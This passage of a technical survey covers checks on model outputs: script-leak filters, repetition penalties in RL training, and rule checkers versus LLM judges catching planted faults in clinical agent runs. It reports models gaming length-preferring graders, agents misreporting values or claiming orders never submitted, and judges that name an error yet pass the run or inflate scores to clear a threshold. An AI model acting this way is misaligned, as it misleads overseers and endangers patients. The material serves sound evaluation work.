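With `expected` set to `{"LATIN"}`, the function finds no control tokens but returns `{cite:2}`, `分` and `钟`. The two Chinese characters mean "minutes", so the instruction is correct and a judge might well accept it.

Identifying a character's script from the first word of its Unicode name is a shortcut that causes errors. The micro sign in "50 µg" counts as a letter, but its name is "MICRO SIGN", so the function rejects a correct dose. It also rejects コーヒー, the Japanese word for coffee, even when Japanese is expected, because the name of the long-vowel mark begins with "KATAKANA-HIRAGANA". A table of scripts avoids both errors. *SASFT* (2025), which also aims to train away unexpected language switches, uses GlotScript, a tool that identifies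 scripts from ranges of Unicode characters.

If an application shows the answer while the model is still writing, the filter has to run on the text as it arrives. It should hold back the last few characters each time, in case a marker is split between two pieces.

### Sound answers that the filter rejects

Many good answers contain a second script, and leaks are rare. If a fault corrupts 0.25% of answers, a filter that catches every leak but also rejects 0.5% of good answers will reject about two good answers for each leak it catches.

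The prompt often shows which scripts to expect. A script that the user has written in is probably acceptable in the answer, and so is the script of any language the user names:

```
LANGUAGES = {"Thai": {"THAI"}, "Russian": {"CYRILLIC"},
             "Japanese": {"CJK", "HIRAGANA", "KATAKANA"}}

def expected_scripts(prompt):
    scripts = {"LATIN"} | {script(c) for c in prompt if c.isalpha()}
    for name, extra in LANGUAGES.items():
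        if name in prompt:
            scripts |= extra
    return scripts
```

For "How do you write 'egg' in Thai?", the function returns Latin and Thai, so the filter accepts the answer "ไข่". For the question about boiling an egg it returns only Latin, and the Chinese characters still fail. Each exception also lets some real leaks through:

| Sound answer | Condition that lets it pass | Leak that can now pass |
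|---|---|---|
| A translation into Thai | The prompt names Thai | Stray Thai elsewhere in the answer |
| Comments on a Russian quotation | The prompt contains Cyrillic | Stray Cyrillic |
| A program with Chinese text in it | The filter skips code blocks | Stray characters in the code |
| An explanation of a control token | The prompt contains that token | A real leak of the same token |

The exception for code is risky. The Decoder lists both broken code and odd characters among the symptoms of the Claude faults, so a filter that skipped code could have missed some of the damage. Parsing the code separately would catch some errors, but Python accepts variable names in most writing systems, and a stray word in a comment doesn't cause a parsing error. A safer exception would cover only quoted text and comments within the code, and only if the prompt gives a reason to expect that writing system.

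Other exceptions depend on the main language of the answer. TLPO's detector ignores web addresses, email addresses, function names and units of measurement in Latin letters, so it doesn't flag "kg" in a Korean answer. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes removing mathematical notation before looking for switches between Chinese and English. A filter for English answers also needs to ignore mathematical notation, or it would reject an answer about geometry for containing π.

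Names are harder because the prompt may contain no clue. An answer about a Chinese poet might properly include the poet's name in Chinese characters, even if the user wrote in English and never mentioned Chinese. A judge could review the rejection by answering a narrow question, such as "Does this answer have a good reason to contain these characters?" This is easier to answer consistently than a question about overall quality. The code's rejection of a leaked control token can be final unless the user asked about tokens.

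Like rejecting language switches after generation, preventing them during generation can also block legitimate ones. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) tested a filter that suppresses tokens in unwanted languages as the model writes. The filter cut unwanted switching roughly tenfold in models that answer without extended reasoning, but it also made legitimate switches less frequent. The paper measured legitimate switches on translations whose reference versions contained Latin letters, for example in a brand name within a Chinese sentence.

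### What the filter catches and what it misses

TLPO puts the chance that its detector misses a foreign character at "practically zero" because Unicode fixes the script of every character. That estimate comes from how the code works, not from measurements on real leaks. It holds only for text that the exceptions don't cover and for languages that use different scripts. SASFT limits its detector to Chinese, Russian and Korean because script alone can't separate English from French. A stray French sentence in an English answer would pass, as would stray Chinese in a Japanese answer, since Japanese uses many of the same characters.

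Nonsense in the right script also passes a leak filter. In February 2024, ChatGPT produced meaningless sequences of words. OpenAI (2024) explained that low-level code on some configurations of its graphics chips had returned incorrect results, so the model chose slightly wrong numbers for its tokens. xAI's chatbot Grok had a similar problem in August 2026. Begeek's *Grok déraille chez certains utilisateurs et génère du charabia* (2026) reports that xAI called it a rare and temporary bug, and says it mainly affected the Grok Lite version. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) reports that xAI described its services as operational. A monitor that tests only whether a service replies would also have shown them as operational. A judge should do better than a leak filter on text like this, because the whole answer is bad.

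*Chinese Characters in ChatGPT* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes Chinese gambling phrases that appear in ChatGPT conversations and programming tools. A leak filter is better suited to these phrases, though their cause is unclear. Models can also learn to mix languages in training, so a flagged character doesn't prove that the serving software is at fault.

Counting the flags by server can help to find out. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) defines a suitable measure:

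r = (number of responses containing the unexpected language) / (number of responses)

The count should include only prompts that give no reason to use that language. If r rises on only one type of chip, the model's training is an unlikely cause. OpenAI's engineers found it valuable to trace reported Codex conversations to the exact hardware that produced them. A live filter should therefore record the server with each rejection, and any retry should go to a different server.

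Developers who run their own serving software can also monitor signals other than the text. Zhipu AI used speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a quick process draft several tokens that the main model then accepts or rejects. The model accepted few of the drafted tokens when the output was garbled and nearly all of them when it was repetitive. The company's monitor stops an answer longer than 128 tokens if the accepted length falls below 1.4, and any answer if the acceptance rate exceeds 0.96. This could catch nonsense written in the right script, though very predictable text, such as a long table of zeros, might trigger the upper limit by mistake.

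Structural checks cannot find the hardest serving faults, which produce well-formed responses with wrong answers. *Ekka* (2026), a paper on diagnosing errors in the software that serves language models, describes such bugs. Running the same questions, with known answers, on every type of hardware may reveal them. When OpenAI tried this for Codex, it found slightly worse results on some older machines and removed those machines.

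## Repetition and mixed languages in the training of GLM-4.5

Engineers can repair serving software that inserts stray characters, but if the model itself has learned to mix languages or repeat itself, the developer has to change the training. Zhipu AI did this for GLM-4.5, an older model than GLM-5, by including a step called "Pathology RL" in the last stage of training. This step targeted language mixing, excessive repetition and formatting mistakes. According to the technical report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), these faults often appeared in less than 1% of outputs.

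### Why rare faults are hard to train away

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. GLM-4.5's training builds on a method called GRPO, which compares each answer's reward Rᵢ with the rewards of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Training makes an answer more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if Aᵢ is negative. A penalty for repetition changes Aᵢ only if some answers in the group repeat themselves more than others. If 1% of answers loop and each group has eight answers, 92% of groups contain no loop, so the penalty has no effect on them.

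Zhipu AI therefore gathered and trained on prompts that were highly likely to trigger the faults. If a prompt triggers a loop 30% of the time, 94% of its groups of eight answers will contain at least one loop. A prompt that triggers a loop every time is less useful, because all eight answers may get the same penalty.

The report says this lowered the remaining error rates further, but gives no rates before or after. It also doesn't describe the detector or explain how Zhipu AI found the prompts. One way to find them would be to run each candidate prompt many times and count the outputs that a detector flags.

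Zhipu AI also used structural checks elsewhere in training. Its list of filters for selecting model-written answers as training examples starts with one that removed repetitive, very short and truncated answers. Checks of correctness and scores from reward models come later in the list. If an agent made a malformed tool call, the training software stopped the attempt and gave it a reward of zero.

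*GLM-5* (2026) doesn't describe a separate step for these faults. It lists "language disfluencies" among the errors that general training should reduce, and combines rules with reward models. The project page for the later GLM-5.2, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, still links to that report. The repetition that users saw in GLM-5 came mainly from a serving fault, so it is weak evidence about whether the newer training was worse.

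### Mixed languages

Rewarding correct answers can make stray text more common. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes reasoning that earned a reward despite containing gibberish tokens, which probably taught the model to produce more of them. The report's detector flags a token that appears to be rare and to which the model assigned less than about a seventh of the probability it would have if all tokens were equally likely. Unlike a script test, this could flag a stray word in the expected alphabet.

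Besides penalties, another remedy is to add training data. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, investigated why its M2.5 model mixed other languages into Japanese answers. Many Japanese tokens were so rare in the later training data that the model's output weights for them had drifted, and MiniMax concluded that the model was confusing them with tokens from other languages. It added about 500 conversations in which the model copied shuffled lists of tokens, so that each of the 200,064 tokens in the model's vocabulary appeared at least 20 times.

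In 100 answers to a question about Japanese New Year's gifts, the number containing Russian characters fell from 47 to 1. The number of Korean stories containing Chinese characters fell from 49 to 38 according to MiniMax's table, but its text gives the starting figure as 30, so there may have been no improvement. MiniMax suspects the Chinese characters came from training samples that mixed Korean and Chinese. Each figure comes from a single prompt, so the overall rates could be quite different.

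### Three ways to detect repetition

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. If a text has N n-grams and U of them are distinct, the share of duplicates is

D = 1 − U/N

The longest repeated span is the largest number of consecutive words that occur in two places without overlapping. If wᵢ is the word at position i, it is

S = max{s : wᵢ…wᵢ₊ₛ₋₁ = wⱼ…wⱼ₊ₛ₋₁ for some j ≥ i + s}

The compression ratio is

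C = (size of the text) / (size after compression)

Many compression programs replace repeated text with a short reference to an earlier copy, so looping text has a high C. Ordinary English prose usually shrinks to between a half and a third of its size, while a 60-byte sentence repeated 100 times would shrink from 6,000 bytes to roughly 100. Computing the ratio doesn't require splitting the text into words, which helps with languages such as Chinese. However, the method used by gzip looks back only about 32,000 bytes, so it misses loops with longer cycles.

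A short loop that repeats "Wait, let me check." four times has 16 words and 14 3-grams. Ignoring punctuation and capitals, only four of the 3-grams are distinct ("wait let me", "let me check", "me check wait" and "check wait let"), so D is 1 − 4/14, or 71%. A list of a shop's opening hours, with "Monday: 9 to 5" and the same for each day through Friday, has 18 3-grams, of which 14 are distinct, so D is 22%. A threshold of 50% separates the loop from the list.

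The same threshold fails on a wordier list and on a loop at the end of a long answer:

| Text | Duplicate 3-grams | Duplicate 10-grams | Longest repeated span |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait, let me check." four times | 71% | 43% | 8 words |
| "Monday: 9 to 5." and so on, for five days | 22% | 0% | 3 words |
| "Monday: the library is open from nine to five." and so on, for seven days | 59% | 0% | 8 words |
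| 800 words without repetition, then "Wait, let me check." fifty times | 19% | 19% | 100 words |

With 3-grams, the 50% threshold rejects the library's hours and passes the long answer. No threshold would work for all four texts, because the long answer scores lower than either list. 10-grams solve the problem with the lists, since any ten consecutive words include the name of a day. Measuring only the last 200 words solves the problem with the long answer by raising its D to 98%.

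The longest repeated span doesn't distinguish the short loop from the library's hours, because both score 8. But the score grows as a loop continues, while adding more days to the list leaves it at 8.

A threshold also matters when D is a penalty. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting forged images and text, subtracts D for 3-grams from the reward, so even slight repetition lowers the reward. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) applies a penalty only when D exceeds a threshold, so a small amount of natural repetition goes unpunished.

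### Finding and stopping loops

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted an answer as looping if some 30-gram appeared at least 20 times. Of the four texts in the table, this rule would flag only the long answer. They tested open models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. When the models always chose the most likely token, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it was trained on, looped in 4%. The small model looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest.

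Part of their explanation is that a useful next step is harder to learn than a restatement. Suppose that at some point in the training data, the correct step comes next 70% of the time and a restatement of a known fact 30% of the time. A model that can't tell the correct step from four others spreads the 70% over all five, giving each 14%. Restating is then the most likely choice, so a model that always picks the most likely option will keep restating. A higher temperature reduces looping, but small models' answers remain longer than those of the models they learned from.

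*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that string matching was ineffective for detecting loops because they take varied forms. The training software instead stops an answer when 3,000 tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99. It ends loops early because very long repetitive answers threatened to make training unstable. Pipis and colleagues likewise report that a model becomes more confident as it repeats itself. The rule might also stop a model that is correctly copying a long document, and MiniMax gives no rate of false stops.

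Sampling settings can make a loop impossible to leave. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) analyses min-p sampling, which discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1 and a repeated token at 95%, the cutoff is 9.5%, so a runner-up at 4% is discarded and only the repeated token remains. If this happens at every token in the loop, the model can never leave it. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* recommends min-p for removing gibberish, so a developer who uses it against stray characters should also watch for loops.

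### The penalty in Phi-4-reasoning-plus

*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes how Microsoft used RL to train Phi-4-reasoning-plus on mathematics problems. The reward includes this penalty, in which f is the count of the most frequent 5-gram, provided that it occurs more than five times:

R_rep = −max( (5-grams occurring more than 5 times) / (all 5-grams), f / (words/5) )

In the long answer from the table, the most frequent 5-gram occurs 49 times in 1,000 words, so the penalty is 49/200, or about 0.25. In the list of the library's hours, "the library is open from" occurs seven times in 63 words, so the penalty is 7/12.6, or about 0.56. The list is a good answer, but its penalty is more than twice that of the repetitive long answer. If the list covered only five days, it would get no penalty. Such lists were presumably rare in the mathematics training, but a developer who copied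 this formula for a general assistant would encounter them.

The penalty has a weight of 1/13, against 8/13 for the accuracy score, so the loop would lower the reward by only 0.019. This can still have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If the eight answers would otherwise earn equal rewards, the 0.019 accounts for all of that spread.

Some structural faults override accuracy. If an answer lacks the token that marks its end, the accuracy score becomes −0.5 even if the answer is correct. If a marker around the reasoning is missing or misused, the score becomes −1, the lowest a wrong answer can get.

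### Why a model grader may not be enough

Repetition was a problem for automatic grading long before language models. *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) examined how a program that scored essays for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, could go wrong if it were the only marker. Repeating text was one of the tricks that earned high scores. A later summary, *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), reports that newer versions of the program flag such essays. DeepMind filtered the training data of its 2021 model Gopher, discarding web pages in which repeated lines, paragraphs or n-grams made up too much of the text.

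RL can also teach a model to exploit rewards for length. The medical model in *Gazal-R1* (2025) was rewarded for longer answers and began to repeat phrases to lengthen them, so its developers added a 3-gram penalty. MiniMax found that its model graders preferred longer answers regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Better training data for the graders often failed to prevent this, so MiniMax monitored answer lengths during RL and recalibrated the graders when the model started to exploit this preference.

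This is only indirect evidence about loops, since a grader may score long answers higher but still penalize repetition. Most of the judges that graded feedback for dental students marked down answers that ended in repeated or unrelated text, but one hardly did, so a developer can't rely on a judge to catch loops without testing it on answers that contain them.

### What a penalty can damage

The clearest evidence of harm comes from *HAPO* (2025), a paper on training models to reason concisely. *HAPO* tested a penalty equal to the share of tokens in repeated 3-grams. This shortened answers but lowered accuracy by about 5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 8% on the harder MATH500 and 9% on AIME 2024. The paper suggests that the penalty was too strong and that longer n-grams and a lower weight might help. Reasoning about a hard problem often requires restating an equation or returning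 to an earlier case, and a 3-gram penalty discourages both.

Other rules could penalise ordinary formatting. *ReasonXL* (2026), which trains models to reason in European languages, penalises four or more identical characters in a row. This rule would penalise the number 10000 and the row of hyphens under a Markdown table heading. Code often repeats the same lines with different variable names, and songs repeat their refrains. A general assistant therefore needs separate thresholds for such outputs, or an exemption when the user requests them.

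Other papers limit the harm a repetition penalty can do. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) applies the penalty to the repeated tokens instead of the whole answer. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) increases an existing length penalty by only 10% for repetition. It counts only exact repeats of sentences with at least eight words, numbers or operators, and it exempts the final answer.

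*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) counts an answer as a loop only if its text recurs and it reaches the length limit without ending naturally, so an answer that repeats an equation and then finishes doesn't count. For a gate, this seems safer than a repetition threshold alone, because code can read the stop reason and a valid list will normally end by itself. But it would miss an answer that repeats a paragraph ten times and then stops.

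A response may contain good work even if it later falls into a real loop. When Mahdavi and colleagues generated their training data, they used a detector that flags any repeated span of at least 200 tokens. In their later proof tests, the attempts they cut short at the start of a repetition averaged 1.46 points out of 7 for one version of the model, while attempts that finished normally averaged 1.12. For another version, the shortened attempts scored slightly lower than the finished ones, 1.20 against 1.27.

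Mahdavi and colleagues also reduced looping without a penalty, by removing 219 training examples in which the model had received the strongest hints but made no progress. The number of attempts that finished normally rose from 820 to 927 out of 1,440, while the average score hardly changed.

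## Unsafe actions by clinical agents: rules and judges on the same faults

An AI agent working in a patient's health record can write clear text, with no loops or stray characters, and still endanger the patient, for example by ordering ten times the right dose. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted such faults in agents' runs and compared the number caught by a benchmark's own grader, a rule-based checker and six model judges.

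### The runs and the planted faults

The runs took place in a simulated health-record system with 100 de-identified patients. Physicians had written 300 tasks for it, such as looking up a laboratory result or ordering a referral, and Ghafouri added 15 that involve replacing magnesium or potassium. The agent can read from the record and submit orders to it. Here is an invented run:

```
Task:   Check the patient's magnesium and order a replacement if it is low.
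Read:   latest magnesium result -> 1.2 mg/dL
Order:  magnesium, 2 g
Answer: Magnesium was 1.2 mg/dL. I ordered 2 g.
```

Two open models attempted every task twice. Ghafouri counted a run as sound only if it passed both the benchmark's grader and the stricter checker. Where suitable agent runs were lacking, Ghafouri wrote scripted runs from the benchmark's reference solutions. This gave 193 sound runs, 56 of them scripted. Nearly all the runs with medication orders were scripted, so the dose errors are weak evidence of how agents write such orders.

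Each of the 416 faulty copies has one of eight types of fault. For example, deleting the line that reads the magnesium result would create a skipped laboratory check but leave the order and answer unchanged. Changing the answer to "Magnesium was 2.1 mg/dL" would create a misreported value. The wrong patient numbers and codes were all valid ones from the dataset, so a purely structural check would probably pass most of the copies.

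Beyond form, the checker's rules test whether the agent acted on the right patient, looked up the required result before ordering, chose the correct dose, reported values that the record supports and submitted every order it claimed to have submitted. The benchmark's grader compares the agent's answers with reference answers and applies rules to the submitted orders. A hospital has no reference answers for its live cases, so it could use the checker and the judges but not this grader.

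### Why detection alone misleads

A judge that flags every run catches every fault. Ghafouri therefore reports paired discrimination, a measure from Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*. The judge grades each faulty run and the sound run it came from separately. Among n such pairs, let b₁₀ be the number in which the judge flags only the faulty run, and b₀₁ the number in which it flags only the sound one. Then

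Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁)/n

Pairs in which the judge flags both runs or neither add nothing to Δ, so a judge that flags every run has a Δ of 0. Suppose a judge flags 90 of 100 faulty runs but also flags the sound versions of 30 of those 90. Its detection rate is 90%, but b₁₀ is 60 and Δ is 0.6.

Δ equals the detection rate minus the false-reject rate on the same pairs. In the notation used for the judges of student feedback, this is q₀ + q₁ − 1. When a judge grades two systems, the measured difference between their pass rates is the true difference multiplied by this factor.

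Mohammadi's tests show how far detection and Δ can diverge. They used 300 faulty runs and 100 sound ones from a simulated customer-support desk that handles refunds. A small Llama judge detected 99% of the faults, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, and its Δ was about zero. A larger judge, Qwen2.5-14B, saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of four types, none of which had changed the reply. After an update to the software that ran the model, it flagged only 20% to 26% of them with the same prompt, and Δ was zero both before and after the update.

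The clinical results include a less extreme case. The average judge flagged 95% of the runs with a skipped laboratory check, but Δ for this fault was at most 0.74, so the judge must also have flagged at least a fifth of the corresponding sound runs.

### What the judges needed to see

Ghafouri varied how much of each run the judges received. These are averages over the six judges when the prompt told them to examine every step:

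| What the judge received | Sound runs flagged | Δ, answer unchanged by the fault | Δ, answer changed by the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 54% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus the agent's tool calls | 39% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| The same, plus the record's responses | 7% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 6% | 0.81 | 0.59 |

A judge that sees only the final answer cannot distinguish a faulty run from a sound one if both end in the same answer. The judges also failed when the answer had changed, because they had nothing to compare it with. Showing them the record's responses raised Δ most for misreported values, by 0.64.

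Adding the agent's reasoning lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18. The reasoning may make a wrong value look better supported than it is. Sun and colleagues' judges of computer-using agents had a similar weakness. Rewording the instructions changed Δ by at most 0.10, much less than changing the evidence did.

### What each grader caught

The judges' figures here come from the fullest view, with the agent's reasoning included:

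| Planted fault | Number | Benchmark's grader | Rule checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
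| Order reported but never submitted | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader passed all 38 skipped laboratory checks because it tests only the answer and the submitted orders, and skipping a lookup changes neither. The checker caught all 38 because one of its rules requires the lookup. The checker passed all 60 wrong codes, and none of the rules Ghafouri describes compares a code with the task. A judge can read the task and notice that the agent ordered a different test.

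Taking a majority vote of the six judges made their weakest result worse. The average judge caught 49% of the misreported values, but the majority caught only 35%. Voting raised detection of ignored laboratory results, which the average judge caught more often than not, from 78% to 85%.

Dose errors are a good case for making the code checker's verdict final. The checker caught all 18. MedGemma 27B, a model with medical training, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges, all general-purpose models, missed none. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests medical reasoning over health records, likewise uses rules to check whatever can be looked up in the agent's log or the policy documents.

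### Do rules and judges miss the same faults?

The checker missed 120 of the 416 faults (29%), and the judges' majority vote missed 56 (13%). If their errors were independent, rejecting a run when either one flags it would catch 96% of the faults. It actually caught 97%, so 11 to 14 faults got past both.

The faults that both the checker and the majority of judges missed must all be misreported values, because the checker missed only wrong units, wrong codes and misreported values, and the majority of judges caught every wrong unit and wrong code. Of the 60 misreported values, the checker missed 18 and the majority of judges missed 39. If these errors were independent, both would miss about 12 of the same values. The observed number is close to that, so the errors look roughly independent within this type as well.

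The 97% still depends heavily on the mix of faults. The combination caught about 80% of the misreported values and all of the other faults. If half the planted faults had been misreported values, it would have caught about 90% overall.

Combining the six judges raised Δ from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85, a much smaller gain than adding the checker gave. The judges caught 84% of faults on average. If each caught that share and their errors were independent, a majority of at least four would catch 94%. The actual majority caught 87% because the judges tended to miss the same faults.

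The larger panels described earlier had the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were even more strongly correlated among accurate frontier models, including models from different providers. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), another study of checks on agents' actions, also found that errors were less correlated between rules and judges than between two judges.

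But a rule and a judge can miss the same faults. Mohammadi's eight rules missed 100 of the 300 faults at the support desk, and the Qwen judge missed 43 when it was given every step. These miss rates, 33% and 14%, are close to those in the clinical study. If the errors were independent, the rules and judge together would again detect about 95% of the faults, but Mohammadi's figures imply only 86%.

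The rules and the judge both tended to miss invented promises in the final reply, such as a courier collection that nobody had arranged. No rule checked the reply, and the judge missed 41 of these 50 faults. Using the rules alongside the judge would have caught only two more faults. A developer choosing a new rule should therefore look at which faults the judge misses, since a rule that detects many faults may add almost nothing if the judge already catches them.

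### False rejects and natural faults

The clinical study can't measure how many sound runs the checker would reject, because a run had to pass the checker to count as sound. Adding the checker to the judges therefore couldn't increase the number of sound runs rejected in this test.

In the unmodified agent runs, the checker flagged 9 of the 587 runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted, or 1.5%, which gives a rough idea of how often it raises false alarms. In all nine, the agent was right to order nothing but hadn't looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision. Whether these count as false alarms depends on whether the hospital requires the lookup or only the outcome matters.

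The judges' false rejects could be a bigger problem in practice. If 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would point to a real fault. At a fault rate of 5%, 63% would.

Real agents may also produce a different mix of faults. Of all 1,260 agent runs, 25% broke at least one of the checker's rules, most often through missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders or orders that the agent reported but never submitted. The checker handles these kinds of fault well, but the counts come from the checker itself, which can't measure how often agents use a wrong code.

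Even within one type of fault, planted cases can be easier to catch than those a model produces on its own. At the support desk, a judge that checked every step caught 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early. When a model ran the desk, the same judge flagged only 6 of 13 such cases. In the seven it passed, the model stopped after looking up the order and then sent a reply that sounded like a resolution, which never happened in the planted cases.

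### Omissions

Most of the clinical judges flagged the omission of a laboratory check, though partly because they tended to flag the sound versions too. Judges are much worse at detecting the omission of a fact from a long document.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested language models as judges of the kind of clinical note that AI scribes draft from recorded consultations. The judge received the transcript and a note. The researchers had removed one fact, such as a drug allergy, from some notes and added or altered one in others. They tested eight versions of the judge, which differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a score or a yes/no verdict, and whether it answered once or eight times.

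Fox and colleagues also use the term "paired discrimination", but for a different measure: the share of pairs in which the flawed note scores below the sound one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5 instead of 0. The eight judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Even the judge with the best score on omissions flagged only 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact, compared with 6.5% of the sound ones.

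Asking explicitly about completeness, taking eight votes and letting software rewrite the prompt all failed to produce a usable detector. Fox and colleagues suggest that a model asked "is anything missing?" has nothing to examine, because an omission leaves no text. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) likewise found that judges were close to chance at telling complete answers to medical questions from incomplete ones.

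Splitting the task into small checks worked better. A model first lists the facts that the transcript establishes, without seeing the note. A judge then decides for each fact whether the note contains it. On a held-out set of notes, this method scored 0.79 on omissions, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 across three runs of the best ordinary judge. Giving an ordinary judge a similar list but asking for a single score produced only about a third of the gain, so most of the gain came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact.

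This test might favour the method, because the researchers built the benchmark in much the same way, by listing facts from transcripts. However, a separately written prompt that also checked facts one by one scored about as well. A physician co-author who didn't know which verdict came from which judge agreed with the fact-by-fact method on all ten disputed notes.

Detection is still low. A version that flags a note if any critical fact is missing caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. A single prompt that tells the model to list and check the facts itself, and lets it reason, caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2%, at roughly a tenth of the cost per note. However, the single prompt only gives a low score as a warning, while the longer method names the missing fact.

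Both methods did worst when the removed fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The single prompt caught 4 of 57 such cases and the rule about critical facts caught none. Some of these misses are arguably correct, since the fact is still in the note, but a doctor who reads only the section on examination findings would not see it.

The skipped laboratory check is easier to catch because there are few things to look for and most are known in advance. At the support desk, where the prompt set out the required procedure, the judge that checked every step caught all 50 refunds made without an eligibility check and flagged none of the 100 sound runs.

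### Verdicts that acknowledge an error and excuse it

Judges sometimes find a fault and pass the run anyway. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts while investigating the misreported values. In nine, the judge's explanation included the contradiction between the reported value and the record. With a sample of 40, the true share could be from about 12% to 38%.

Mohammadi found the same pattern in the invented promises. In 11 of the 41 that the judge missed, it mentioned the promise in its explanation and accepted it. This count is probably somewhat low because it comes from a keyword search of the explanations, some of which were cut short in storage.

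This also happens when judges give scores. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares model and expert grading of people's mathematics solutions, describes two cases in which the judge named the student's key error and still gave too high a score. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), models that graded answers about images often recognised an error without penalising it enough. The gap between recognising and penalising errors was smaller when the models compared two answers. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) reported the same problem in older models, but found that using the explanations as well as the scores helped only slightly.

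Most wrong verdicts probably don't come with such an admission. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), judges compared pairs of answers and explained their choices. People then read the explanations without seeing the answers. When a judge disagreed with the human label, 87% of its explanations supported its wrong choice and only 2% supported the right one. Admissions may have been so much rarer here because choosing the better of two answers is more subjective than checking a number against a record.

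When the judge does report the error, code can make the final decision instead. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) recommends this after testing a model that audited research materials. The auditor marked one type of planted fault as critical in 22 of 23 cases but didn't lower the score as far as its instructions required. It also rounded up its overall score in 17 of 23 audits, just enough to reach the threshold for acceptance.

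For the clinical agents, the judge could return a list of contradictions, and the harness could ignore its verdict:

```
reply  = {"contradictions": ["answer says 2.1, record says 1.2"],
          "verdict": "safe"}
reject = len(reply["contradictions"]) > 0
```

The clinical notes offer some evidence that this can help. Fox and colleagues turned the same set of fact-by-fact verdicts into a decision in two ways. Averaging the verdicts into a score caught 7.6% of the notes that had an omission, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. A fixed rule that flagged any missing critical fact caught 20.6%, and both methods flagged the same share of sound notes.

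Nobody has tried such a rule on the clinical agents. If nine in 40 is typical of the judges' misses, the average judge would detect about 60% of misreported values with the rule, up from 49%. The rule would also reject any sound run in which the judge listed a trivial mismatch, such as a rounded number, so the prompt would have to define what counts as a contradiction.

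## Mathematics answers: when the rule is too strict and a model reviews its rejections

When a rule finds a tenfold overdose in an agent's order, its rejection can be final. But when rules compare a mathematics answer with a reference answer, many of their rejections are wrong, while their acceptances are nearly always right. Several research groups therefore treat acceptances as final and have a model review only the rejections.

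### How a rule compares two answers

Suppose a question asks for an angle, and a model ends its working with `\boxed{45^\circ}`, where `\boxed` is the LaTeX command that draws a box around a final answer. A rule-based verifier extracts the text in the box, converts it into a symbolic expression and compares that expression with the reference. Here are three correct answers that such a rule can reject:

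| Reference | Model's answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| π/4 | 45° | Notation |
| {2, 5} | 5, 2 | Order |
| C(n, 4), the number of ways to choose 4 things from n | n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 | Equivalent form |

The angle and the formula are real cases from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The pair of numbers is invented, but *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one widely used checker is brittle when the order differs.

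A rule can fail when it extracts an answer, converts it to a number or compares it with the correct one. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes a public ranking of open models that required answers in the form "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." If a model wrote "So it's 1/9", the rule extracted nothing. It also failed to convert "100%" into a number, and it treated "k = 1" and "1" as different answers. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, replaced the rule with a better one called Math-Verify and regraded all 3,751 models. Scores rose by 4.66 points on average, but those of DeepSeek's models almost tripled because the old rule couldn't extract boxed answers, which shows that a strict rule can distort a ranking as well as lower scores.

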